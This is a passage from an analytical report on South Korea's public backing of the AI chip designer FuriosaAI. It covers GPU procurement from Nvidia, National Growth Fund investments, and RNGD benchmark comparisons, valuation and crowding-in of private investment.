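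The centre is due to open in 2028 in Haenam, in the southwest, with 15,000 AI chips and 40 megawatts of power, and will cost about 2.5 trillion won. Korean NPUs now have a research zone, where designers can test prototypes and move proven products into commercial service, according to 한 (2026), in *"AI 공급망 핵심 국가로"…정부·민간 협력 '국가AI컴퓨팅센터' 착공*. The government says it will raise the share of Korean chips over time, but without the earlier target.

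The National Growth Fund helps finance the centre. Asia Business Daily reported that in April 2026 the fund approved an investment that completed the operating company's 400 billion won of capital, and that up to 2 trillion won of loans would follow. The fund therefore has a financial interest in both FuriosaAI and a potential large customer.

FuriosaAI has useful connections to the consortium. Naver, whose cloud subsidiary is a member, owns FuriosaAI shares, as does the investment arm of Kakao, another member. But Rebellions has connections too, since Samsung Electronics makes its chips and KT's cloud company sells access to them. Han named no Korean chip supplier for the centre.

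It is also unclear how much room is left for Korean chips. The plan for 15,000 chips includes both GPUs and NPUs, but Bae counted 15,000 GPUs from the centre towards the government's separate target of 50,000 GPUs. If both figures count physical chips, GPUs would fill the whole centre. The GPU target may instead be in B200 equivalents, a measure of computing power, so fewer than 15,000 newer, faster GPUs could count as 15,000.

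### What the state buys from Nvidia

At the end of October 2025, Nvidia announced that it would supply South Korea with more than 260,000 GPUs by 2030. The buyers still have to pay for them. *Gov't says Nvidia's Korea pledges remain intact despite Jensen Huang's exit* (Nam, 2026) reports that the government, Samsung Electronics, SK Group and Hyundai Motor Group were each allocated 50,000. That leaves about 60,000 for Naver Cloud, the other buyer.

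The state's share is about 35,000 GPUs that it buys directly and 15,000 that it expects from the National AI Computing Center. By November 13, 2026, the government had secured about 21,000 of its direct purchases and expected the other 14,000 by early 2027 (안, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "젠슨 황 사임에도 GPU 공급·협력 계속"*). These figures are also in B200 equivalents. Bae gave no delivery figures for the private buyers, who account for four fifths of the agreement.

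The ministry buys GPUs through cloud companies, which install and operate them. In May 2026 it selected Samsung SDS, Naver Cloud and Elice Group as preferred bidders for that year's project, worth about 2 trillion won, according to *2조원 규모 정부 GPU 사업 우선협상대상자에 삼성SDS·네이버클라우드·엘리스그룹* (최, 2026). The ministry's draft budget for 2027 raises spending on AI computing from 2.08 to 3.85 trillion won, an increase that would pay for more than 130 projects the size of NIA's.

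Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12, 2026, which raised doubts about this arrangement. The science ministry and the presidential AI committee held emergency meetings the next day. Nvidia assured the ministry that the company, not Huang personally, had committed to the 260,000 GPUs. Nam reported that some industry observers were less sure, because parts of the wider cooperation may have depended on Huang's verbal promises.

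The ministry found no disruption to supply. But one resignation abroad led two government bodies to review the country's AI plans within a day, which supports the government's argument for domestic chips. 안 and 최 (2026) reported in *젠슨 황 사퇴에 韓 정부도 긴급 대응⋯GPU·AI 협력 영향 점검* that the committee decided to study using a wider range of chips, including Korean NPUs. The committee's vice-chairman, Ha Jung-woo, later said that uncertainty over Nvidia's leadership could be an opportunity for Korean NPUs.

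### The fund's loan for Hyundai's GPUs

Two weeks after Huang resigned, the National Growth Fund approved the 2.2 trillion won project to buy about 20,000 GPUs for Hyundai Motor Group. HMG AI Factory will buy the GPUs and lease them to Hyundai, Kia and other group companies, which will use them to train and run AI models for self-driving cars and robots (Choi, 2026, *Korea backs Hyundai AI project in W4.3tr growth fund approvals*).

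| Source of money | Shares (billion won) | Loans (billion won) |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced Strategic Industry Fund | 216 | 1,000 |
| Hyundai affiliates | 224.8 | – |
| Private lenders | – | 763.3 |
| Total | 440.8 | 1,763.3 |

Hyundai has not named the maker of the GPUs, but it is almost certainly Nvidia. Hyundai has an allocation of 50,000 Nvidia GPUs under the 2025 agreement. In October 2025, the group announced a goal of using 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the generation that includes the B200 (Faisal, 2026, *South Korea Approves $1.65 Billion for Hyundai to Buy 20,000 GPUs*). Hyundai could still choose AMD for some of the GPUs, or a newer Nvidia generation. The data centre is due to begin full service in early 2030, and neither the order date nor the GPUs' location before then is public.

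The fund is providing 1.216 trillion won, more than three times its investment in FuriosaAI and about twice its combined investment in FuriosaAI and Rebellions. The comparison exaggerates the state's preference for GPUs, because most of the Hyundai money is a loan. The fund should get the loan back with interest, but it could lose everything it paid for FuriosaAI's shares.

But a low-interest loan is also a subsidy. If HMG AI Factory gets the fund's planned rate of about 2% and would otherwise pay 4%, it would save 20 billion won in the first year, more than the NIA project costs. Neither Choi nor 도 reported that the company must buy Korean chips for part of the work.

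### Do the two policies conflict?

The government says the chips do different jobs. In the NIA project, it plans to keep GPUs for training and use NPUs for inference, because civil servants mostly need answers and summaries from trained models. RNGD is an inference chip, so the government could not have bought it instead of a GPU for training. FuriosaAI also only started volume production in January 2026, after the Nvidia agreement.

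GPU purchases can even help Korean chips. The government gives some of its GPUs to companies developing Korean AI models, and NIA wants its new chatbot to use domestic models such as K-EXAONE and A.X, which can run on NPUs. If Korean developers couldn't train competitive models, Korean chips would have fewer likely first users.

FuriosaAI itself argues for using both Korean and Nvidia chips. Its chief technology officer, Kim Han-joon, told an industry meeting in August that most large AI companies buy chips from several suppliers to avoid depending on one, according to 서 (2026), *배경훈 부총리 "특정 외산 GPU만으로 안돼"…AMD·퓨리오사AI '反앤비디아 진영' 구축(종합)*. At the same meeting, Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon said that building an AI data centre takes more than installing foreign GPUs.

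GPUs can also do inference, so if a data centre already owns a GPU with spare time, an NPU is worth buying only if it saves more in electricity than it costs. In the earlier example of a one-kilowatt chip, halving the power use saved $2,850 over five years, which is far below the price of a data centre chip. Many of the state's rented GPUs have spare time.

In a separate scheme, the ministry rents GPUs from cloud companies for businesses and researchers. Of the 620 it allocated in 2025, 71.5% ran at less than half their capacity, and the figure for 2026 was 73.2%. The ministry told 남 and 한 that usage varies with research schedules and that it had allocated all the GPUs it owned. It did not explain how it calculated the rates. Still, a user whose GPU runs at less than half its capacity has little reason to apply for an NPU.

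Software strengthens this effect. Most of the 2025 NPUs that had not reached service were at the conversion or optimisation stage, where users adapt a model to the new chip. Users with subsidised GPUs can usually skip that work, because developers tend to write models for Nvidia's tools first. 남 and 한 cautioned that the stage figures do not prove software caused the delays. The figures are, however, consistent with that explanation.

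Procurement rules may be another obstacle. According to 권, Rebellions' chief executive, Park Sunghyun, told the National Assembly debate in September that public projects such as the National AI Computing Center should compare how AI chips actually perform instead of following one foreign GPU's specifications. He would profit from the change, but his complaint is plausible because a tender that specifies a GPU excludes an NPU however well it performs.

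The two policies are therefore compatible for training but conflict for inference. The conflict will grow as the government buys more GPUs, because the ones it now uses for training will later be available for inference, already paid for. The next few years matter most for FuriosaAI, which needs large customers for its current chip while it develops the next one.

### Quotas and other remedies

In July 2026 FuriosaAI's chief executive, June Paik, proposed that the government set a target for Korean chips to make up 30 to 40% of the chips in the country's planned AI data centres, which are to have a total capacity of 18 gigawatts. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung promised to do everything possible to get Korean chips into use but did not accept a figure, according to *국내 대규모 AIDC 구축에 국산 NPU 활용 늘려야* (박, 2026).

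The target is far beyond what Korean designers can supply today. At the National AI Computing Center's ratio of 15,000 chips to 40 megawatts, 18 gigawatts would support 6.75 million chips, and 30% would be about 2 million. FuriosaAI plans to make just over 40,000 in 2027. The data centres will take years to build, and production could grow in that time, but an early quota would either delay construction or force operators to accept whatever chips were available.

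A cheaper remedy would be to consider both GPUs and NPUs for the same work. The ministry currently takes applications for them separately and keeps no record of users who switch from one to the other. Lawmaker Kim Woo-young proposed allocating both according to performance, cost and power efficiency, especially for inference. In September, an official at the agency that runs the schemes also said it should look for GPU-based projects that could use NPUs. Considering both chips together would give FuriosaAI a chance at much larger orders without guaranteeing it any. NIA's comparison should provide some of the data needed to do this in 2027.

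## Can FuriosaAI compete with Nvidia on the evidence so far?

RNGD can probably compete with one of Nvidia's smaller data centre cards when power is limited and the AI model is medium-sized. There is no evidence that it can compete with Nvidia's best systems, which run large models far more cheaply than the smaller card does. Several Korean companies use RNGD in live services, but FuriosaAI's revenue in 2025 was only 5.7 billion won, or about $4 million.

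### Why memory speed limits inference

The chip normally has to reread all the model's weights from memory for each token it produces. A model with 32 billion weights of one byte each takes up 32 gigabytes. RNGD's memory delivers 1,500 gigabytes per second, so reading the weights once takes about 21 milliseconds. A single card could therefore produce at most 47 tokens a second for one user, however fast it calculates.

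The arithmetic takes much less time. RNGD can perform 512 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 341 in the time it takes to read one byte. Each weight needs two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so with one user the chip's arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Serving many users together reduces this waste because the chip can read the weights once for all of them. At about 170 users, the arithmetic would take as long as the reading. However, the chip must also store and reread a record of each user's conversation, which takes more memory and time as users are added.

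FuriosaAI therefore gave RNGD 48 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). FuriosaAI's *Implementing HBM3 in RNGD* explains that this memory needs complex packaging and is hard to cool, so few companies other than the largest chipmakers use it. RNGD also has 256 MB of faster memory on the chip itself, but this can hold less than 1% of a 32 GB model. ServerNews' *Южнокорейский разработчик ИИ-ускорителей FuriosaAI привлёк $620 млн при оценке $2,9 млрд* (2026) gives the on-chip memory's speed as 384 TB per second, 256 times that of the HBM.

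The tensor contraction design makes better use of the arithmetic units and the fast memory. Suppose a chip can only multiply blocks of 64 rows, and one step of a model needs 80. The chip has to process two blocks, and 48 of the 128 rows do no useful work. Peddie describes RNGD's arithmetic units as reconfigurable, so the compiler can fit them more closely to each calculation. The compiler also keeps some intermediate results in the fast memory. But the chip still has to read the weights from the HBM for every token, so memory bandwidth limits its speed.

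### How RNGD compares with Nvidia's chips

FuriosaAI compares RNGD with Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a 2025 card that fits in ordinary servers. The table adds the B300, a much larger Nvidia chip for AI data centres.

| | RNGD | RTX PRO 6000 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum power | 180 W | 600 W | about 1,400 W |
| Memory | 48 GB HBM3 | 96 GB GDDR7 | 288 GB HBM3E |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.5 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
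| Bandwidth per watt | 8.3 GB/s | 2.7 GB/s | 5.7 GB/s |

RNGD and the RTX PRO 6000 read their memory at almost the same speed, but RNGD uses less than a third of the power. This is partly because RNGD's HBM needs less energy to move each bit than the GDDR7 graphics memory in Nvidia's card. Nvidia's B300 also uses HBM, and RNGD's lead over it is much smaller.

The lead disappears when the rest of the system is included. An RNGD server with eight cards uses 3 kilowatts, less than half of it for the cards, and gets 4 GB/s of bandwidth per watt, about twice as much as a server with eight RTX PRO 6000 cards. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 B300 chips that uses around 140 kilowatts, also gets about 4 GB/s per watt. RNGD's main advantage over that system is that it is easier to install. Many existing data centres can supply 15 kilowatts per rack and cool it with air, while the Nvidia rack needs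 liquid cooling and a far larger power supply.

### What the tests found

LG became FuriosaAI's first major customer in July 2025, when LG AI Research, the group's AI laboratory, approved the RNGD chip after seven months of evaluation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Chip Challenger FuriosaAI Scores First Major Customer LG* (2025). The laboratory tested the chip on two versions of its EXAONE 3.5 language model, with 7.8 billion and 32 billion weights, processing up to about 4,000 or 32,000 tokens at once. RNGD delivered 2.25 times the performance per watt of LG's GPU system.

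FuriosaAI did not name the GPU when it announced the result. Its product page, *Furiosa RNGD PCIe Card*, now identifies it as the A100, which Nvidia released in 2020. Nvidia had released two newer generations of data centre GPUs by the time LG finished testing. The test is therefore good evidence that LG could save electricity by replacing its old GPUs, but not that RNGD was better than the new GPUs LG could have bought.

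LG also measured speed for a single user. Four RNGD cards running the 32-billion-weight model produced 60 tokens a second with the shorter text limit and 50 with the longer one. Together, the four cards can read 32 GB about 188 times a second, which sets a theoretical maximum of about 188 tokens a second if each weight takes up one byte, or 94 if it takes up two. The 60-token result is roughly a third of the first maximum and two thirds of the second. Some loss is normal, because cards that share a model must exchange results for every token.

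FuriosaAI's own tests against the RTX PRO 6000 are more relevant, since that card is still current. *RNGD outperforms RTX Pro 6000 with the latest SDK* (2026) compares how many users four cards of each type could serve with Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B at 20, 30 or 40 tokens a second per user. Adjusted for power, RNGD served 1.8, 1.9 and 2 times as many users as Nvidia's cards at those speeds. At the 30-token target, RNGD users also waited less time for the first token, 1.1 to 2.1 seconds compared with 2.7 to 4.4 seconds on Nvidia's cards.

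These results depend heavily on the speed target. FuriosaAI's *RNGD serves up to 7.4× more SLO-compliant users than RTX Pro 6000* (2026), another account of the test with the same date, used targets of 30 to 50 tokens. It put RNGD's advantage at 2.2 to 7.4 times, with the highest figure at 50 tokens. FuriosaAI had tuned its software for this model and the range of speeds tested, so RNGD may do worse with other models.

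At 30 tokens a second, an RNGD server served about 95 users and a server with Nvidia's cards about 94. RNGD's advantage came from its lower power use. A rack limited to 15 kilowatts could hold five RNGD servers but only two of Nvidia's, so it could serve 2.5 times as many users with RNGD. Part of that gap arises because racks hold only whole servers, and the two Nvidia servers leave 1.8 kilowatts unused.

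A later test showed a smaller advantage. In August, FuriosaAI and its partner Lablup, which makes software for managing AI chips, again ran Qwen3-32B on four cards of each type. FuriosaAI's *Benchmarking RNGD on Backend.AI* (2026) reports that RNGD produced 1.3 to 1.5 times as many tokens per watt as Nvidia's cards. With 256 simultaneous requests, its total output was 95% of theirs.

The two results probably differ because they count power differently. The April calculation used each server's maximum power, which is 55% lower for RNGD. In the August test, RNGD drew only 30 to 44% less, probably because Nvidia's cards rarely ran at their maximum. The August figure is the better guide to an electricity bill, but the April figure matters more to a data centre that has to reserve enough power for every server's maximum.

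Nvidia's card also has a faster 4-bit mode, but FuriosaAI and Lablup used 8-bit weights in the August test. Jarvislabs' *What NVFP4 Gets You on the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell* reports that storing Qwen3-32B's weights in Nvidia's 4-bit format roughly doubled the card's output compared with 16-bit weights, with no measurable loss of accuracy on two tests. The gain from 8 to 4 bits would be smaller, but it could still cancel much of FuriosaAI's advantage of 1.3 to 1.5 times.

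RNGD's prospects look weaker for large models. *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Performance per Dollar*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, compares chips running a model with 397 billion weights, using July 2026 prices. At 56 tokens a second per user, the GB300 NVL72 cost 2 cents per million tokens and the RTX PRO 6000 cost 19 cents. Even with twice the RTX PRO 6000's performance per dollar, RNGD would be far behind the GB300. A model this large has to be split among many chips, and the GB300 rack has very fast connections between them. RNGD cards exchange data over PCIe, the standard connection inside servers, so they would probably struggle like the RTX PRO 6000. The largest model that FuriosaAI reports validating on RNGD has 236 billion weights.

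### Is RNGD cheaper?

The government's chatbot project priced an RNGD server at 286 million won, or about $216,000. Electricity to run it at full power for five years, at 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, would add $17,000, bringing the total to $233,000.

SemiAnalysis estimated that an RTX PRO 6000 costs a large cloud company $0.68 an hour to own and run. Eight of them would cost about $238,000 over five years. The RNGD total is almost the same but excludes cooling, the building and financing, so at this price RNGD probably costs slightly more for similar output. A large customer would presumably pay less per server than the government did in a small order. Even so, FuriosaAI can't rely on electricity savings to win customers who have plenty of power.

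### Customers and sales

Three prominent Korean companies use FuriosaAI's RNGD chip. LG runs EXAONE on it, and LG's IT services company uses it for AgenticWorks, a platform that automates business tasks, according to FuriosaAI's *LG CNS deploys RNGD for cloud inference*. Samsung SDS rents out access to RNGD through its cloud service. Upstage uses the chip to summarise search results on Daum, a Korean web portal, as 전 reported. These are paying businesses with live services, which is much stronger evidence than a laboratory test.

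However, LG has not switched entirely to RNGD. It also runs its models, including the 236-billion-weight K-EXAONE, through FriendliAI, which serves AI models on GPUs. Upstage is an independent company, but the National Growth Fund also owns shares in it, so its choice of chip is slightly weaker evidence of demand than a sale to a company with no ties to the programme would be.

The biggest foreign project is a data centre in Stockholm. According to FuriosaAI (2026), the American company I/ONX plans to install 1,800 RNGD cards there in a first phase due to open in early 2027, and more than 7,000 later. Together, the 8,800 cards equal 44% of FuriosaAI's planned production for 2026. They would work alongside GPUs and, at the 375 watts per card that FuriosaAI's own servers use, would need about 3.3 of the site's 15 megawatts.

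The Stockholm plan is not yet a completed sale. In August the partners were still testing the technology, integrating the software and planning the chip supply. At the government's price, the 1,800 cards in the first phase would bring in about 64 billion won, eleven times FuriosaAI's 2025 revenue. I/ONX would probably negotiate a discount, and it may buy cards without servers, but even a third of that amount would be more than triple the 2025 revenue.

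Production has grown quickly. In January 2026, FuriosaAI received from TSMC the first 4,000 of the 20,000 chips planned for that year, according to Seok's *FuriosaAI begins mass production of second generation AI chip RNGD*. In July, 이 (2026) reported a 2027 target of 40,000 to 50,000 chips in *퓨리오사AI, NPU 내년 '4만장' 2배 증산…엔비디아 독점에 도전*.

Sales are harder to judge. At the government's price of about 36 million won per card, including the server, 20,000 cards would bring in about 715 billion won. At a third of that price, they would still bring in about 240 billion won, more than 40 times the company's 2025 revenue. Financial News reported that FuriosaAI was still losing money in June. If its 2026 revenue is only 20 or 30 billion won, most of the cards will have gone unsold, shipped too late to count toward that year's revenue, or been sent out for trials.

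Nvidia's revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2026 was more than $200 billion, about 50,000 times FuriosaAI's annual revenue. FuriosaAI plans to make about 60,000 cards in 2026 and 2027 combined, which together would have as much memory bandwidth as about 11,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. Nvidia's 2025 agreement with South Korea allocates 50,000 GPUs to Hyundai Motor Group alone. FuriosaAI doesn't need to match Nvidia to become profitable, but at this scale it can't replace Nvidia as South Korea's main supplier.

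### Software, memory and Taiwan

Developers have written AI software for Nvidia's GPUs since the company introduced CUDA, its programming platform, in the 2000s. New models usually work on those GPUs on the day they are released. RNGD's compiler has to support a new model's operations before the model can run well on the chip. Many users of the government's Korean chips were still converting or optimising their models months after receiving the chips.

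FuriosaAI has reduced this problem for common models. Developers can load models from Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, and run them with a substitute for vLLM, a popular program for serving them. FuriosaAI also offers models that it has already compiled for RNGD. Inference is easier to move between chips than training, because an application that sends questions to a model doesn't have to be written for a particular chip.

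The software is also improving. In one month before the April test, software changes alone raised RNGD's output by 25% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 47% with 32. These gains suggest that RNGD can still become faster, but they also show how much its performance depends on FuriosaAI's engineers, who can't tune every new model this way. Nvidia has far more engineers, and many outside developers it doesn't pay also improve software for its chips.

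Memory supply could limit FuriosaAI's production. The company says it has secured enough for 2027, but the American memory maker Micron expects the industry's shortage to worsen into 2028, as Dina reported. The 40,000 cards planned for 2027 need about 1.9 million GB of HBM, a small order for a memory maker, so FuriosaAI has little bargaining power compared with Nvidia, which buys far more. South Korea's position in memory may help, since FuriosaAI lists the Korean company SK Hynix among its partners.

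Manufacturing in Taiwan is the clearest limit on independence. Besides TSMC, FuriosaAI's listed partners include two other Taiwanese companies, the chip design firm GUC and the computer maker Asus. A Korean design lets FuriosaAI decide which models to support first and protects customers from Nvidia's decisions on price and supply, but not from a blockade or an earthquake in Taiwan.

To move RNGD to a Samsung factory in South Korea, FuriosaAI would have to redo and retest much of the chip's layout, because engineers lay out a chip for one manufacturer's process. A new generation is a better time to switch because it needs a new layout anyway. Samsung also makes 2-nanometre chips. But FuriosaAI is developing its next chip with Broadcom, which relies mainly on TSMC, so a switch seems unlikely.

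### The third-generation chip

The 2-nanometre chip, code-named Stork, is meant for the large cloud data centres where RNGD is weakest. It will use HBM4 or HBM4E, newer, faster kinds of HBM. Digital Citizen's *FuriosaAI and Broadcom are building a 2nm AI inference chip* reports that a preview image appears to show two large computing chips in one package with space for 12 memory stacks. If each stack holds 36 GB, the total would be 432 GB, nine times RNGD's memory and 50% more than the B300's.

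Such a chip could hold much larger models and read them much faster, but it would also make FuriosaAI more dependent on scarce memory. Making 10,000 of these chips would take 4.3 million GB, more than twice as much as all the RNGD cards planned for 2027 would need. FuriosaAI would also be competing with Nvidia for the newest kinds of memory.

The new chip's launch date is uncertain, but RNGD took about 15 months to go from the first customer samples to volume production. At that pace, the new chip would reach volume production in early 2028 even if samples were ready in December 2026. FuriosaAI has more money this time and an experienced partner, so it may move faster. But Nvidia releases a new generation about once a year, so the chip will have to compete with successors to the B300.

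The Series D round can probably pay for much of the new chip's development but not for large-scale production. The production deal of more than 200 billion won under discussion with Broadcom would leave at most 620 billion from the round. Suppose each RNGD card costs 10 million won to make. The 40,000 cards planned for 2027 would then take another 400 billion before customers paid for them, leaving about 220 billion for salaries, software and everything else the new chip needs. FuriosaAI can use income from RNGD to produce the new chip if the card sells well, but if sales are slow, it will probably have to raise money again before the new chip earns anything.

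## Is too much public money going into too few chip companies?

FuriosaAI and Rebellions account for 40% of the money that the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund agreed to spend on shares in 2026, but only about 2% of everything the National Growth Fund approved. The fund could survive losing both investments. It is less clear that FuriosaAI needed this much public money, because private investors were reportedly interested in buying 400 billion won of its shares before the fund approved its own purchase, and they eventually paid about that amount.

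### How concentrated are the fund's investments?

By the end of November 2026, the fund had approved 620 billion won for the two companies, or 40.4% of the year's direct investments, according to 이데일리. That implies direct investments of about 1,535 billion won in total, which is almost exactly the sum of the individual approvals.

| Company | Business | Approved in 2026 | Billion won | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
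| HD Hydrogen | Fuel cells | November | 400 | 26% |
| FuriosaAI | AI chips | May | 370 | 24% |
| Rebellions | AI chips | March | 250 | 16% |
| HMG AI Factory | GPUs for Hyundai | November | 216 | 14% |
| Wonik Robotics | Robot hands | August | 150 | 10% |
| Upstage | AI models | April | 100 | 7% |
| CJ 4DPlex | Cinema technology | August | 50 | 3% |
| Total | | | 1,536 | 100% |

The source did not say whether the 400 billion won for HD Hydrogen includes private money. All of it probably comes from the fund, because the total matches Edaily's percentage only if it does.

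The two chip designers, FuriosaAI and Rebellions, make up 40% of the total. That is well above the 29% that any two of the seven investments would make up if all were the same size, but it is hardly extreme, and FuriosaAI is not the largest investment. The percentage changes quickly because the fund has bought shares in so few companies. The two made up 67% of the total before the fund approved the HD Hydrogen and Hyundai investments on November 26, so lawmakers who criticised the fund in October were looking at a much more concentrated portfolio.

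The National Growth Fund had approved 28.3 trillion won in all forms by then, and the 620 billion is 2.2% of that. Most of the rest is loans, which borrowers must repay, whereas shares can become worthless. The 40% is therefore the better measure of how much the fund's profits and losses on shares depend on two companies, while the 2.2% is more useful for judging whether those losses could endanger the programme.

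Counting only chip designers understates the risk. FuriosaAI, Rebellions, Upstage and Hyundai's GPU company all depend on demand for AI, and together account for 936 billion won, or 61% of the direct investments. AI's share of the whole programme was much smaller, at 24% in May, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Okwon Visits FuriosaAI* (2026). If spending on AI fell sharply, all four companies would probably lose value together, while a fuel cell maker might not.

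The programme's indirect channel, which has raised more than four times as much as the direct investments, should spread the money more widely. 박 reported that its private managers must invest part of it in small and mid-sized companies. They were not due to start until December 2026, so the government itself chose most of the investments in the programme's first year.

Private investment in South Korea has also become more concentrated. The three companies that raised the most took 55.8% of all AI startup funding in the first half of 2026, up from 29.6% in 2025, according to a Software Policy & Research Institute study reported in *Korea's AI startup funding boom benefits select few* (Nam, 2026). The share going to developers of AI services and applications fell from 54.3% to 21%, while the share for chips and models rose from 25.6% to 60.2%. People in the industry told Nam that general-purpose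 AI models now do much of what specialised applications used to, so investors prefer technology that is hard to copy.

The institute named Rebellions, FuriosaAI and Upstage among the companies behind the shift, and the National Growth Fund invested in all three. The figures therefore partly measure the fund's own decisions, so they aren't independent evidence that the state made the same choices as the market.

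### Is the price too high?

FuriosaAI's valuation, excluding the new cash, roughly tripled in the 15 months between its bridge round and the end of its Series D.

A startup's value can triple because investors think it is more likely to succeed, even if they don't expect it to become a bigger company when it does. Suppose investors thought in July 2025 that FuriosaAI had a 10% chance of being worth 10 trillion won one day, and would otherwise be worth nothing. They would value it at 1 trillion won. If they later raised the chance to 30%, they would value it at 3 trillion. In the 15 months after July 2025, FuriosaAI gave them reasons to raise it by starting volume production and getting more customers to use its chip.

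The price is still very high, at more than 650 times FuriosaAI's 2025 revenue. The company's 2027 production plan allows a more useful comparison.

| Cards sold in 2027 | Price per card | Revenue | Valuation as a multiple of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 36 million won | 1,440 billion won | 2.6 |
| 40,000 | 12 million won | 480 billion won | 8 |
| 10,000 | 12 million won | 120 billion won | 32 |

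The higher price is what the government agreed to pay per card, including the server, and the lower price is a third of that. If FuriosaAI sells everything it plans to make, a valuation of 3.8 trillion won looks reasonable for a company growing so fast. If it sells a quarter of the cards at the lower price, investors will have paid 32 times revenue for a company that has already missed its plan. The valuation depends mostly on sales that nobody can check until 2027.

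The valuations of similar companies are only a limited guide to what FuriosaAI is worth. Groq's 2025 valuation was more than twice FuriosaAI's, so investors have paid high prices for inference chip companies in the United States too. But Groq is only one company, and it also sold access to its chips through its own cloud service.

Rebellions is a closer comparison. Its valuation rose from 1.9 trillion won in 2025 to 3.4 trillion won in March 2026. If the March figure includes the 640 billion won it had just raised, the value of its existing business rose by about 45%. The value of FuriosaAI's existing business rose by almost 200%, although over a longer period and from a much lower starting point. A general rise in the valuations of Korean chip design companies can explain only part of FuriosaAI's increase.

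Some of the general rise may come from public money. In Asia Business Daily's *Concentration of Investment in a Few Companies May Inflate Valuations*, a venture market expert warned that putting too much capital into a few technology companies could rapidly push up their valuations. When many funds are raised at once, their managers have to compete for the same few good companies. The article appeared in February 2026, before the National Growth Fund had bought shares in any company.

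### Did the state set the price?

The first estimates of FuriosaAI's value came from the private sector. KoreaTechDesk's *FuriosaAI Launches ₩700 Billion Pre-IPO Funding with Mirae Asset and Morgan Stanley* cited industry officials who valued the company at around 3 trillion won. The article said the round came eight months after the July 2025 financing, which places the round in about March 2026. It also gave Rebellions' valuation as 1.9 trillion won, so it probably appeared before Rebellions announced its new valuation on March 31.

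| Date | Event | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | FuriosaAI's bridge round | 1 trillion won, after the new money |
| About March 2026 | Industry estimate for FuriosaAI's next round | about 3 trillion won |
| March 31, 2026 | Rebellions completes its round with the fund's money | 3.4 trillion won |
| May 28, 2026 | The fund's committee approves the FuriosaAI investment | not announced |
| October 29, 2026 | FuriosaAI completes its round | 3.8 trillion won, or about 3 trillion before the new money |

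If the 3 trillion won estimate excluded the new money, the price hardly changed between March and October. The fund apparently accepted a price that FuriosaAI's advisers were already discussing with investors.

That doesn't make the estimate a market price. Mirae Asset Securities and Morgan Stanley were working for FuriosaAI, and an estimate made during fundraising is not an offer to buy. By March, everyone involved also knew that the government planned to finance Korean chip designers. Investors pay more for a company if they expect the state to keep funding it, so the government could have raised the price without proposing one. In April, 박 described Rebellions' round as a turning point in how investors valued the country's AI chip startups.

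The fund also had strong bargaining power, because it was buying 45% of the new shares. If it had insisted on valuing the existing business 20% lower, at about 2.4 trillion won, its 370 billion won would have bought 11.5% of FuriosaAI instead of 9.7%. The public figures show no sign of a discount. The fund may have won better terms instead, but the terms are secret.

A lower price would have had drawbacks for the policy. FuriosaAI's founder and employees would have kept less of the company, and some earlier investors might have objected. A private fund would weigh those objections against its own return. The National Growth Fund also wants FuriosaAI to succeed as a Korean company, so it has less reason to press for a low price.

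### Did public money attract private money?

Governments often justify this kind of investment by arguing that it attracts private investors, which economists call "crowding in". Public money can also crowd out private investors by buying shares they would have bought, or it can simply make a round larger. The plans for FuriosaAI's round changed as follows.

| | State bodies (billion won) | Other investors (billion won) | Total (billion won) |
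|---|---|---|---|
| Expected in April 2026 | about 300 | 400 | about 700 |
| Plan approved in May 2026 | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Final round in October 2026 | 420 | 400 | 820 |

In April, Asia Business Daily's *National Growth Fund Poised for Direct Equity Investment in 'K-Nvidia' Puriosa AI* reported that FuriosaAI had confirmed 400 billion won of demand from private investors in South Korea. The round then grew by about 120 billion won, all of it from the state.

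The foreign investment looks like better evidence of crowding in. Foreign investors contributed $110 million (about 145 billion won), and most had no earlier connection with the company. The state's stake may have reassured them. Asia Business Daily's *Growth Momentum Fueled by the National Growth Fund*, an interview about Rebellions, calls this effect "K-certification". The fund's approval shows that the government has examined and supports a company, which should help it attract foreign capital. However, most of the private money in Rebellions' round came from one Korean group, Mirae Asset. FuriosaAI had also hired Morgan Stanley by January, so it was probably looking for foreign investors before the fund made any direct investments.

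Foreign money did not raise the private total. Korean investors other than the three state bodies contributed about 255 billion won, well below the 400 billion won of Korean demand reported in April. Some of that demand may have been interest that never became an offer. FuriosaAI may also have given Korean investors fewer shares to make room for foreign ones, who can introduce it to customers abroad. If it turned away Korean investors while selling 420 billion won of shares to the state, public money replaced private money.

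FuriosaAI's records could settle this by showing how much each private investor offered before May 28, whether the offer depended on the fund taking part, and how much the company turned down.

- If private investors made firm offers at the same price and FuriosaAI refused them, the state crowded them out.
- If the offers required the fund to invest, or arrived only after its approval, the state crowded them in.
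- If private investors would have paid the same 400 billion won either way, the state only made the round larger.

The stable private total fits the last of these best. It doesn't rule out crowding in, because investors in April already expected the fund to take part and might have offered less without it. But the government can't show that private investment rose after its decision.

Market-wide figures don't show much crowding out. South Korean startups and smaller companies raised 11.7 trillion won in the first ten months of 2026, up 91% from a year earlier, according to the market tracker The VC, which Nam cited. The FuriosaAI, Rebellions and Upstage rounds total 2.02 trillion won. Even if the tracker counted all of that, investment in other companies still grew by 58%. The number of deals fell by 28%, to 1,008, so fewer companies benefited. The fund might have contributed to the drop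 by drawing attention to a few large companies, but the rise of general-purpose AI models would have hurt many small software companies anyway.

### Are officials picking companies?

Lawmakers at the October audit criticised more than the alleged favours to FuriosaAI and Upstage. Song Eon-seog complained that the fund favoured certain regions and large companies, according to 박. FuriosaAI fits the complaint about regions because its offices are in Seoul, but it is a small company, and supporting it moves money away from the big industrial groups.

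Park Jun-tae of the opposition People Power Party objected to how the government had encouraged people to put their savings into the programme's retail fund. The fund's second offering, of 600 billion won, had opened eight days before the audit to weaker demand than the first (Jun, 2026, *State-backed AI fund draws cooler demand in second offering amid loss concerns*). FuriosaAI's 370 billion won came from guaranteed bonds, not from these savers, but a large loss on a well-known company could still make the public more reluctant to invest in the fund.

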